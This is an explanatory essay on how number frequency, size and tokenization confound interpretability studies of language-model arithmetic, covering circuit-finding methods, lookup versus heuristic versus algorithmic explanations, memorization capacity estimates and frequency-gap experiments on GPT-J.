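# Number frequency as a confound in studies of language-model arithmetic on small numbers

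## Why circuit studies use small, common numbers

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most such models will complete "226 − 68 =" with "158", although nobody programs arithmetic into them. Since about 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and which of its parts compute it, have been investigating how models do this. Arithmetic suits this research because every problem has one right answer and a short script can produce thousands of problems.

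Almost all of this work uses small whole numbers, typically no larger than 300, for a practical reason related to how models read numbers. But small numbers are also the ones people write most often, so they appear far more often than large ones in training data, and models tend to answer more accurately on numbers that appear more often. Anything researchers find inside a model as it solves these problems may therefore depend partly on how common the numbers were in training.

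### How a tokenizer splits a number

A language model reads text, including numbers, as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into these tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a string of digits. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each token's position, every layer of the model computes a list of values called activations. From the last position, the model then computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token of output.

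Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use 347 + 231 = 578 to show the effect of tokenization. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 read the problem as four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and write the answer as one. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split every number into its digits, so they read eight tokens and need three forward passes to write 5, 7 and 8. In these models, the token count rises with the number of digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that 99 takes two tokens and 100 takes three in Gemma and Qwen. Mistral and Phi use one more for each number because of the leading space, while Llama 3 uses a single token for each.

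A one-token answer also helps researchers looking for a mechanism, because the model has to do everything that produces the answer in a single pass, by the equals sign. To test the effect of this, Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on three-digit addition, some writing the answer as one token and some digit by digit. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a value off the activations, at the equals sign. In the networks with one-token answers, the probes could recover all three digits of the result by the last layer. In the digit-by-digit networks, they recovered the first digit but did little better than chance on the rest. These were toy models that wrote numbers backwards, units first, so that no digit depended on a carry from a later one. With digits in the normal order, the probes did find traces of the later digits.

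### What one-token numbers make easier

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. The components are usually attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. Researchers find out which components matter through activation patching, in which they replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt and see how the output changes.

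Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked out a version for arithmetic. They take two questions that differ only in their operands (the numbers to which the operation applies), say "How much is 11 plus 7?" and "How much is 40 plus 12?". They run the model on the first question and store its activations. Then they run it on the second, but overwrite one component at one position with the stored value. If the output shifts from 52 towards 18, that component carries something the answer depends on. With *r* for the answer to the first question, *r′* for the answer to the second, and *P* and *P\** for the probabilities before and after the overwriting, the effect is

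$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)-P(r)}{P(r)}+\frac{P(r')-P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

Suppose the probability of 18 rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and that of 52 falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

Patching and reading the answer are simpler when each number is one token, because each operand has one position to patch and each answer has one probability to read. With digit tokens, a multi-digit operand spreads over several positions, and the probability of a multi-digit answer is a product over several passes, each of which depends on the digits already written. The researcher also has to choose which of those passes to patch. Prompts may no longer line up either. Replacing 21 with 226 moves every later token one place along, so the third position in one prompt no longer matches the third in the other.

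Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, apply the same kind of measure to bare prompts of exactly four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =". Once they have a candidate circuit they check its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is neutralised. Neutralising here means replacing each outside component's activation with its average over all the arithmetic prompts, position by position, which again presupposes that a given position always holds the same part of the problem. Their formula is

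$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M)-NL(\varnothing)}$$

where *NL* is the logit of the correct answer (the raw score that the model later turns into a probability) divided by the highest logit of any token. *NL(M)* is its value for the whole model, *NL(c)* its value with only the circuit left intact, and *NL(∅)* its value with every component neutralised. If the three are 1.0, 0.92 and 0.2, faithfulness is (0.92 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9.

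Nikankin and colleagues report an average score of 0.96 for their circuits in Llama 3 8B across the four basic operations. This is a strong result, but they sampled only problems with small operands, so the score doesn't measure how well the same circuits would do with larger or rarer ones.

### The ranges the studies chose

Two more studies complete the most-cited group. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition problems and kept operands to 260 so that no sum would exceed 520, the largest number its tokenizer represents with one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, compared three models on operands below 100 and wrote that they kept to one-token numbers "for simplicity".

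| Study | Model | One-token numbers, by the study's own account | Operands | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J | up to 300 | 1–300 | 1–300 |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | up to 520 | 0–260 | 0–520 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B | up to 520 | 0–300 | one token only |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B | up to 1,000 | 0–300 | one token only |
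| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 0–361 | 0–99 | 0–198 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Pythia-6.9B | 0–557 | 0–99 | 0–198 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Llama 3.1 8B | 0–999 | 0–99 | 0–198 |

The table gives three different limits for GPT-J, probably in part because some include a space before the number and others don't. This type of tokenizer treats "400" with and without a leading space as different strings, and each needs its own entry in the vocabulary. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that their limit of 361 is for numbers with a space. No similar difference explains Pythia's two limits, 520 and 557. For Llama 3 the limit must be 999, since its number tokens have at most three digits. Anyone planning a study would do better to run the tokenizer on the exact prompts than to take a limit from a paper.

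The operands also stay far below the limits set by the tokenizers. Kantamneni and Tegmark wanted answers that are a single token in all three models. GPT-J has the lowest limit, 361, which would have allowed operands up to 180, but they stopped at 99. Nikankin and colleagues could have added numbers up to 499 with Llama 3.

The rule about answers excludes a much larger share of multiplication problems. Two operands of 32 or more give a product above 1,000, so every problem that passes the filter in Llama 3 has at least one operand of 31 or less. Only about 6 per cent of the operand pairs from 0 to 300 pass.

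Both studies also run their patching experiments only on problems that the model gets right. Of the 10,000 additions that Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. For GPT-J, this rule excluded about a fifth of an already narrow set. If the errors fall mostly on the less common numbers, the remaining problems are skewed further towards common ones.

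Some studies have reasons other than convenience. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier circuit study from the same group as the 347 + 231 example, concentrates on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 because they put several digits into a token. If such a model handles hundreds, tens and units separately, the tokenizer cannot have forced it to. This is a good reason to choose these models, but it does not control for how often each number appeared in the training data.

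### Two routes to small numbers

One-token numbers are common numbers, but for different reasons in different models, and the reason affects what a researcher can infer.

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J use plain byte pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. The procedure starts from a vocabulary of single characters. It repeatedly finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text and joins them into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developers fixed in advance. A digit string gets its own token because it is frequent. According to *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), a blog post about GPT-2's tokenizer, every integer up to about 520 has its own token. In total, 916 of the first 10,000 integers do, including every year from 1930 to 2020. The rest are split in unpredictable places: 2249 becomes 2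 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1.

In these models, frequency therefore determines which numbers get their own token, so a researcher who uses only one-token operands is selecting for frequent numbers, intentionally or not. This selection is rough. Singh and Strouse note that GPT-3's tokenizer has a token for 710 and nearly all other multiples of ten, but not for 711. They attribute the gaps to the way the merging procedure builds the vocabulary. The tokenizer may also have learned its merges from different text than the model later trained on.

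In newer tokenizers, frequency no longer determines which short numbers get their own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into chunks of three from the left. Llama 3 and OpenAI's recent open models also give every number of up to three digits a token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). So 711 has a token as well as 710, and a rare number like 937 has one as well as a common number like 100. The three-digit limit still favours common numbers, because numbers under 1,000 are on the whole more common than larger ones. Researchers therefore have much more room with Llama 3 than with GPT-J to choose rare operands that are still single tokens.

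### How fast frequency falls with size

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted every whole number from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages on which GPT-2 trained. That produced 6,046,515 mentions. The frequency *f* of a number *n* roughly follows a power law,

$$f(n)\propto n^{-0.773}$$

so that each doubling of a number cuts its frequency by about two fifths. The ratio between 10 and 300 is 30 to the power 0.773, or about 14: a text of this kind mentions 10 some fourteen times as often as it mentions 300. To get the share of the numbers from 1 to 99, add up *n* to the power −0.773 over that range, which gives 8.67, and divide by the same sum up to 1,000, which gives 17.29. The result is almost exactly one half. The numbers up to 300 take about 71 per cent. Put differently, the average number below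 100 is about nine times as frequent as the average three-digit number.

So the operands that Kantamneni and Tegmark used make up a tenth of the numbers that Llama encodes as one token, but half of the mentions of those numbers. Frequency still varies widely among these operands. On the same curve, 1 is about 35 times as frequent as 99.

Real counts are less smooth than the curve. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined raw number frequencies in another corpus, without using a model, and found regular spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. How often a number occurs therefore depends on its last digit as well as its size.

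Under Benford's law, which describes many real collections of numbers, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30 per cent of numbers begin with 1 and less than 5 per cent with 9. Cacioli found that the OpenWebText numbers were within one or two percentage points of this. The fitted power law alone predicts that only about 26 per cent of mentions are of numbers beginning with 1, so some of those numbers must be more common than it predicts, probably round ones such as 10 and 100. The power law is too coarse for choosing individual operands, and actual counts are a safer guide.

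The imbalance also affects models that read numbers digit by digit. *Benford's Curse* (2025) argues that because small leading digits are more common than large ones, training text is likely to contain a few very common number tokens and a long tail of rare ones, whichever tokenizer is used.

### Three properties that move together

A confound is a property that varies with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. In arithmetic on small numbers, size, frequency and token count confound one another.

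Suppose a researcher finds a circuit on operands from 0 to 99, and it fails on operands in the thousands. The new numbers are larger, so a sum can involve more carries and has more possible answers. They are also rarer in the training text. And the tokenizer splits nearly all of them, so the model needs more than one pass to produce the answer, and the token positions no longer match those on which the researcher found the circuit. Any of these three differences could explain the failure. Success on the original range is just as hard to interpret, because half of all mentions of numbers up to 1,000 are of numbers in that range, and a model that had only memorized many common sums would also do well there.

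Restricting a study to one-token numbers removes token count as a confound, but size and frequency remain correlated within the range. In models like GPT-J, the restriction ties the choice of numbers even more closely to frequency, because the excluded numbers are mostly those that were too rare to get their own token. Some exceptions could help separate size from frequency, such as recent years in GPT-2's vocabulary, which are large, common and one token each. The four studies in the table chose their operands by size.

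Readers often cannot reconstruct the token count. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, and only 11 mention how the models they evaluate split numbers into tokens. Another 83 compare models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

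## Lookup, heuristics and algorithms, and what each predicts

A model that completes "36 + 48 =" with "84" may have stored that particular sum, combined partial rules, or added the numbers by a method that would work on any others. All three explanations predict 84. To choose between them, a researcher has to define each one precisely enough that it makes different predictions about other problems or about what happens when the researcher disables part of the model.

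### Four explanations

Under lookup, the model stores a separate answer for each combination of operands, like a printed table of sums. It has an entry for 36 + 48 only if that sum occurred in training, and that entry does not help the model answer 36 + 49.

A heuristic is a partial rule that narrows the answer without fixing it, but several heuristics together can fix it. For 36 + 48, one rule might favour answers in the eighties, because of the rough size of the operands, and another might favour answers ending in 4, because the operands end in 6 and 8. Only 84 satisfies both. In symbols, each rule *h*ₖ adds something to the score of each candidate answer *c*, and the model outputs the candidate with the highest total:

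$$\text{answer}=\arg\max_c \sum_k h_k(a,b,c)$$

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism they found a "bag of heuristics" and divide the heuristics into direct and indirect ones. A direct heuristic responds to both operands and raises the scores of particular answers, while an indirect one responds to a single operand and supplies a feature to later layers. Either kind can apply to a pair of operands that never occurred in training, because many pairs share the property that triggers it.

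Partial rules produce characteristic errors in the cases they don't cover. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute models' trouble with addition to a rule that uses only one digit of lookahead. A model that writes its answer from the left produces the hundreds digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the tens. The tens digits alone determine that carry unless they add up to 9, when it also depends on the units. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9 and the units carry, so the first digit is 4, not 3. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten. With three numbers to add, the units can carry up to 2, and the uncertain cases rise to one in five. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' report that the rule works fairly well for two operands and fails for more.

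A general algorithm gives the right answer for any operands of the kind it covers, including combinations that never occurred in training. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately, then reverse-engineered the algorithm it had learned. Such an algorithm is general in this sense even if it cannot handle seven-digit operands.

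Finally, a correct algorithm can give wrong answers if the model misrepresents its inputs. Suppose a model's activations for 937 are closer to those it should have for 927. The algorithm then returns 932 for 937 + 5. This is most likely to happen with rare numbers, because training includes few examples that would adjust how the model represents them.

### Why right answers are not enough

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke to language models. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, an operation that gives *x* + *y* when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Their past answers therefore don't determine whether 68 + 57 should be continued with 125 or 5.

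A study restricted to operands below 100 has the same problem, because a complete table of those sums gives the same answers as addition. If the researcher can find pairs that were missing from the training data, correct answers on them are evidence against lookup, but not against a set of heuristics that covers the whole range.

Barman and colleagues suggest tracking how accuracy declines as the numbers grow. They expect a sudden drop if a model lacks the rule, whereas if it has the rule, problems of representation, memory or precision should cause at most a gradual decline. In their addition tests, accuracy was near perfect up to the longest operands in each model's training and collapsed beyond them.

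A sharp drop in accuracy can have other causes, however. Barman and colleagues cite work showing that success on longer numbers depends strongly on how a network represents token positions and on the data format. A change in token count could also cause a drop, so the test is more informative when the larger numbers are still single tokens.

### What a frequency effect can show

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) introduced the performance gap, which is a model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus its accuracy on the least frequent tenth. They argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, however often each number appears in the training text.

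An algorithm predicts equal accuracy on frequent and rare numbers only if the model represents both equally well. An algorithm with poor representations of rare numbers also produces a gap, so a gap alone is not evidence of lookup. Razeghi and colleagues partly anticipated this by taking their operands from the 200 most frequent terms, for which they expected fairly reliable representations. The objection therefore applies less strongly to their results, but "fairly reliable" representations could still differ in quality within the 200. They make no causal claim.

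The two explanations do predict different kinds of gap. If poor representations are to blame, what matters is each operand on its own. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the model represents *a* correctly. If errors on the two operands are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy}(a+b)\approx q(a)\,q(b)$$

no matter how often *a* and *b* appeared together in training. Under lookup, the frequency of the pair matters even among problems whose operands are equally common. The errors should differ too. A model that takes 937 for 927 will be out by 10 on every sum that includes 937, whereas a missing table entry affects one sum.

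The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous, because near-perfect accuracy leaves no room for one. If overall accuracy is *A* and every error falls on the least frequent tenth of problems, the error rate in that tenth is 10(1 − *A*). The performance gap Δ therefore cannot exceed this:

$$\Delta\le 10\,(1-A)$$

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J on converting decades to years. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 76.5 per cent right, with a gap of 39 to 47 points depending on which terms they counted. With eight examples, it got 99.6 per cent right and the gap was zero. They suggest that the model may have generalized because the task only requires appending a 0, or that they counted the wrong frequencies. But at 99.6 per cent accuracy, the gap could not have been more than 4 points whatever the mechanism. A model trained on every conversion often enough to memorize it would produce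 the same result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that Llama 3.1 8B was 98 per cent accurate on sums of operands below 100, so the gap in its accuracy between frequent and rare numbers can be at most 20 points. Razeghi and colleagues write that a gap of zero is probably not sufficient to show reasoning but may be necessary. A gap of zero isn't necessary if poor representations can produce a gap in a model with a sound algorithm.

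### Whether a table would fit

A lookup table for adding small numbers takes little storage. If the order of the operands doesn't matter, there are 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Their sums run from 0 to 198, so specifying one of the 199 possible answers takes log₂ 199 ≈ 7.64 bits, and the whole table takes 5,050 × 7.64, or about 39,000 bits. This is a slight overestimate, because sums near 99 are more common than sums near 0 or 198, and a code could save space by using fewer bits for the common ones. Storing both orders of each pair, such as 36 + 48 and 48 + 36, would nearly double the total.

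Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much transformers can store by training them on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They then calculated how many bits the trained model would save in encoding those strings. As they added data, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a number adjusted during training). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found only 0.785 bits per parameter in their two-layer transformers. They calculated the size of a table with the same formula used above, the number of examples times the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

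| Addition problems | Unordered pairs | Bits per answer | Whole table | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 0.785 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operands 0–99 | 5,050 | 7.64 | 39,000 bits | 11,000 | 49,000 |
| Sums up to 999 | 250,500 | 9.97 | 2.5 million bits | 690,000 | 3.2 million |
| Operands 0–999,999 | 500 billion | 20.9 | 10.5 trillion bits | 2.9 trillion | 13 trillion |

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters. Even at the lowest estimate of its capacity, a table of every sum up to 999 would take up 0.04 per cent of it. Real storage may be far less compact than these figures assume, but even if the table needed a hundred times as much space, it would take up only 4 per cent. Capacity therefore does not rule out lookup for the problems that circuit studies use.

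At 3.6 bits per parameter, the whole of Llama 3 8B could hold less than 0.3 per cent of the table for six-digit addition. Written as "123456 + 654321 = 777777", each problem takes about eight tokens in Llama's tokenizer. Listing all 500 billion problems once would therefore take about four trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the 15 trillion on which the model trained. A model that reliably adds random six-digit numbers must be doing something other than looking up whole sums.

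A model can only memorize sums that appeared in its training data, which limits lookup for small numbers too. OpenAI's developers found that phrases of the form "NUM1 + NUM2 =" and "NUM1 plus NUM2" were rare in GPT-3's training data, and argued that memorization was therefore unlikely to explain its arithmetic. Razeghi and colleagues object that accuracy correlates with much simpler statistics, even the frequency of single numbers. A search for two phrasings would also miss sums in other forms, such as the totals in a table of figures.

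### Whether a model would use one

A network with room for a table will not necessarily learn one. Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo a prime number (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock) and held back half of all problems for testing. For the prime 113, memorizing the training half takes about 43,000 bits by their formula, close to the figure for the two-digit addition table. Small networks with more than enough capacity for this still solved the held-back problems as soon as they had learned the training problems. Larger networks memorized first and generalized later, a delay known as grokking.

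Song and Ye attribute the difference to speed, arguing that bigger networks memorize faster and that, beyond some size, memorizing is faster than learning a general method. By that reasoning, a model with billions of parameters should memorize small sums first. But this is a long extrapolation from small networks trained repeatedly on the same few thousand problems.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier account of grokking based on weight decay, a penalty in training on large parameter values. The penalty for memorizing grows with each further example, while the penalty for a general method stays the same. Above some critical number of examples, the general method has the smaller penalty, and training shifts towards it. Varma and colleagues add that when the set of possible inputs is small, it may contain fewer examples than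 that critical number.

Addition of numbers below 100 has only 5,050 pairs if order is ignored, so a model could learn it as a lookup table. But training text also contains larger sums, and a single method that handles those too would use its share of the model's capacity to solve many more problems.

Varma and colleagues found that some networks trained on close to the critical number of examples got 83 per cent of test problems right. They attribute this to memorization and a general method both contributing. A language model could likewise store answers to the most common sums and use a general method for the rest, so evidence of one mechanism would not rule out the other.

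### Tables inside algorithms

Even the method that children learn at school relies on lookup. To add 347 and 231 on paper, a child recalls 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2, carrying where necessary. The memorized part is a table of 100 single-digit sums. Each sum has one of 19 possible values, from 0 to 18, so storing the table takes 100 × log₂ 19, or about 425 bits. With a rule for carrying, this table is enough to produce every sum in the six-digit table, which takes 10.5 trillion bits. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) draws a similar comparison with mental arithmetic, suggesting that models answer simple problems from associative memory built up by repeated exposure and need a procedure for harder ones.

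A model may also break a problem into steps that aren't taught at school. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a component in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that works on remainders. For 6 + 8, it adds the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100 in parallel, and represents each as a position on a circle, much like Kantamneni and Tegmark's "Clock" method. The model reuses the component for dates. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6, then converts 14 into February. As evidence, Goodfire altered the circles and found that the predicted month changed, but the alterations had to be many times larger than any natural activation, and the company calls its account incomplete.

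This is more general than a table of whole sums, since the same parts are used for every pair of numbers and for several tasks. But the four remainders repeat every 100, so they are identical for 30 and 130. The model needs other information, such as a rough estimate of size, to distinguish 10 + 20 from 60 + 70. A researcher who found a rule like "the answer is about 130" on its own would call it a heuristic.

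Heuristics can therefore form an algorithm. If a model has reliable rules for every possible last digit and every possible tens digit, they always determine a two-digit answer. Unlike an ordinary collection of heuristics, these rules cover every case and always combine in the same way. So a researcher has to ask whether a model stores answers, but also what it stores (whole sums, single columns, remainders or ranges) and how it combines them.

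Whether a model uses lookup, heuristics or an algorithm may depend on its tokenizer. Nikankin and colleagues note that the algorithms people use depend on splitting numbers into digits, so models that tokenize numbers one digit at a time might work differently from the ones they studied.

### Predictions

The table below treats each explanation in its pure form, although real models may mix them. The predictions for larger numbers assume that every number remains a single token. The predictions for removing components are the least certain, because a network can spread one table entry over many components or hold several copies of one step. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell further on problems to which the heuristic applied. Overlapping heuristics would produce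 this result, but an algorithm with some duplicated parts might too.

| | Lookup | Heuristics | General algorithm | General algorithm, poor representations of rare numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by frequency | Rises with pair frequency; flat once the model has stored every pair | Rises weakly, with the frequency of the pattern behind each rule | Flat | Rises with the frequency of each operand; pair frequency adds nothing |
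| Unseen pairs | Fails | Mostly right where enough rules overlap | As accurate as on seen pairs | As accurate as on seen pairs with equally common operands |
| Larger numbers | Fails unless the pair occurred in training | Falls where rules run out | Holds up to the algorithm's limit, such as a number of digits | Declines gradually as the numbers become rarer |
| Typical errors | Specific to one pair; no guide to errors on related sums | Right in one respect and wrong in another, such as the right last digit with the wrong ten | Few; any fault recurs wherever the same step does | The same shift in every sum that includes the badly represented number |
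| Removing components | Loses particular pairs and spares similar ones | Partial loss on problems that share a property | Loss on every problem that needs the missing step, common or rare | The same loss as for the general algorithm; correcting the operand's representation repairs the answer |

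## How accuracy follows the frequency of numbers

The predictions about accuracy and frequency are the easiest of these to test, because a researcher needs only a model's answers and a count of the numbers in its training text. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that models did much better on common numbers than on rare ones. But common numbers also tend to be easier to calculate with, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from frequency.

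### The original experiment

The test requires public training data, which ruled out GPT-3. Razeghi and colleagues instead used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion, all from the research group EleutherAI. All three were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents from 22 academic and professional sources. The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often particular numbers appeared within five words of each other.

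The main problems had the form "What is 24 times 18?" or "What is 24 plus 18?", with a first operand below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. That gives 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. Each prompt began with 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples, and the reported accuracy is an average over five random choices of examples.

To calculate the performance gap, the researchers took each first operand in turn, say 23, and worked out what share of its 50 problems the model got right. They then ranked the operands by frequency and compared the two ends of the ranking:

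$$\Delta(\Omega)=\text{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%})-\text{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%})$$

Here Ω is the set of operands, each with its frequency and accuracy. With 100 first operands, the formula compares the ten most common with the ten rarest. The researchers repeated the calculation for two kinds of pair frequency: how often the two operands appear near each other, and how often the first operand appears near the correct answer.

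These are their results for GPT-J. In the rows marked "hidden sign", the prompt had a # in place of "times" or "plus", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples.

| Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first operand (points) | Gap by operand pair (points) | Gap by first operand and answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
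| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication, hidden sign | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Multiplication, hidden sign | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition, hidden sign | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
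| Addition, hidden sign | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

The 77.6-point gap means that GPT-J solved at least 77.6 per cent of the multiplications with the ten most common first operands and at most 22.4 per cent of those with the ten rarest. Yet even the rarest of these numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

The researchers also tested seven conversions between units of time, counting how often each number appears near the unit's name. With 16 examples, GPT-J converted minutes to seconds with 58.4 per cent accuracy and a gap of 82.7 points, and months to weeks with 84.5 per cent accuracy and a gap of 43.4 points. The gap disappeared only for decades to years, with eight or more examples.

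These figures come from the preprint. The published version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022), instead let both operands run from 0 to 99. With two examples, accuracy was 25.5 per cent on multiplication, with a gap of 69.2 points, and 80.6 per cent on addition, with a gap of 29.2 points. Both sets of figures are in use, so a reader comparing them with another study needs to know which operands each set covers.

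### Reading the gaps

In most of the rows, the gap is larger for pairs than for single operands. This is not necessarily evidence of lookup, because pair frequency depends heavily on how common each number is on its own, and ranking by pairs produces more extreme groups. The most common pairs mostly consist of two common numbers, whereas the ten most common first operands appear with all second operands from 1 to 50, including uncommon ones.

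Suppose that a model adds perfectly but sometimes misreads a number, and that its errors on the two operands are independent. It reads the most common numbers correctly every time, the rarest 85 per cent of the time, and the average number 94 per cent of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 0.94 × 0.94, or 88 per cent. The accuracy gap between the most common and rarest first operands is (1 − 0.85) × 0.94, or 14 points, and the gap between the most common and rarest pairs is 1 − 0.85², or 28 points. GPT-J's results for addition with 16 examples are very close, with an overall accuracy of 88.6 per cent and gaps of 16.4 and 27.3 points, so the larger gap for pairs doesn't require the model to have stored any sums.

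Razeghi and colleagues also note that the gap tends to grow as they add examples to the prompt, and take this as a further sign that the model relies on patterns from its training data. The trend is clearest in the tasks with a hidden sign, but there accuracy starts out so low that it limits the gap. If overall accuracy is *A* and every correct answer falls in the most frequent tenth, accuracy in that tenth is 10*A*, so

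$$\Delta\le 10A$$

With two examples and a hidden multiplication sign, accuracy was 3.1 per cent, so the gap could not have exceeded 31 points. This limit no longer applied with 16 examples. The gap rose from 14.1 to 39.6 points, but accuracy rose proportionally more. The gap therefore fell from 4.5 to 3.6 times accuracy, which means the correct answers became slightly less concentrated on common numbers.

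The same limit affects comparisons between models. The two GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J and mostly solved problems with common numbers. Razeghi and colleagues write that the smaller models rely on the training data much less than the larger ones. But a model that solves few problems cannot have a large gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers, even if it solves only the problems with the most common numbers.

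### What else could produce the gap

Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that confounders may remain. Operand size is the most obvious one. Among numbers below 100, the ten most common must include most of the single digits, while the ten rarest are probably large. The experiment therefore compares problems like 7 × 18 with ones like 87 × 18, and a model might make more errors on the second kind even if 7 and 87 appeared equally often in its training text.

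The answers also differ in length. Kantamneni and Tegmark put GPT-J's single-token limit at 361, while the products in the preprint's experiment run up to 99 × 50 = 4,950. Neither paper makes the comparison, but 3,709 of the 5,000 products (74 per cent) exceed that limit. A few of these may still have their own token. For the rest, the model has to produce at least two tokens and could get any of them wrong.

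A model that got every product up to 361 right and every larger one wrong, however common the numbers, would have an overall accuracy of 26 per cent. It would solve 94 per cent of the problems with first operands from 1 to 10, and 6 per cent of those with first operands from 90 to 99. If those were the most and least common operands, the gap would be 88 points, larger than GPT-J's, although frequency has no effect on this model. The gap would be smaller if some larger round numbers, such as 20 and 50, ranked among the ten most common. Even so, size and answer length could account for most of the gap in multiplication.

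They are less able to explain the gap in addition, because no sum in the preprint's experiment exceeds 149, so every answer is one token. But some additions require more carrying than others. The second operands from 1 to 50 include each last digit five times, so a first operand ending in *u* requires a carry from the units in *u* out of ten of its sums. For example, 29 requires one in nine out of ten sums, while 20 never does. Round numbers are unusually common for their size, so sums with some of the common numbers are easier because they require less carrying.

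Comparing the two versions of the study shows how closely size and frequency are linked. Extending the second operand to 99 roughly doubled the number of problems and lowered two-example accuracy on multiplication from 35.9 to 25.5 per cent, which implies an accuracy of about 15 per cent on the added problems. The same calculation gives about 73 per cent for the added addition problems, compared with 88.2 per cent for the original ones. The new second operands are rarer than the old ones and almost all are larger, so either property could explain the drop.

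### The comparison of 23 and 24

One result is harder to attribute to the size of the numbers. Razeghi and colleagues plot multiplication accuracy against frequency and single out 23 and 24. The number 24 is more common in the Pile, and with two examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy is more than 20 points higher on 24 than on 23. If larger numbers are harder, its accuracy on 24 should be slightly lower.

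Answer length also doesn't help explain why GPT-J did better on 24 than on 23. For both numbers, exactly 15 of the 50 products are at most 361, and 24 has more four-digit products than 23 (nine compared with seven).

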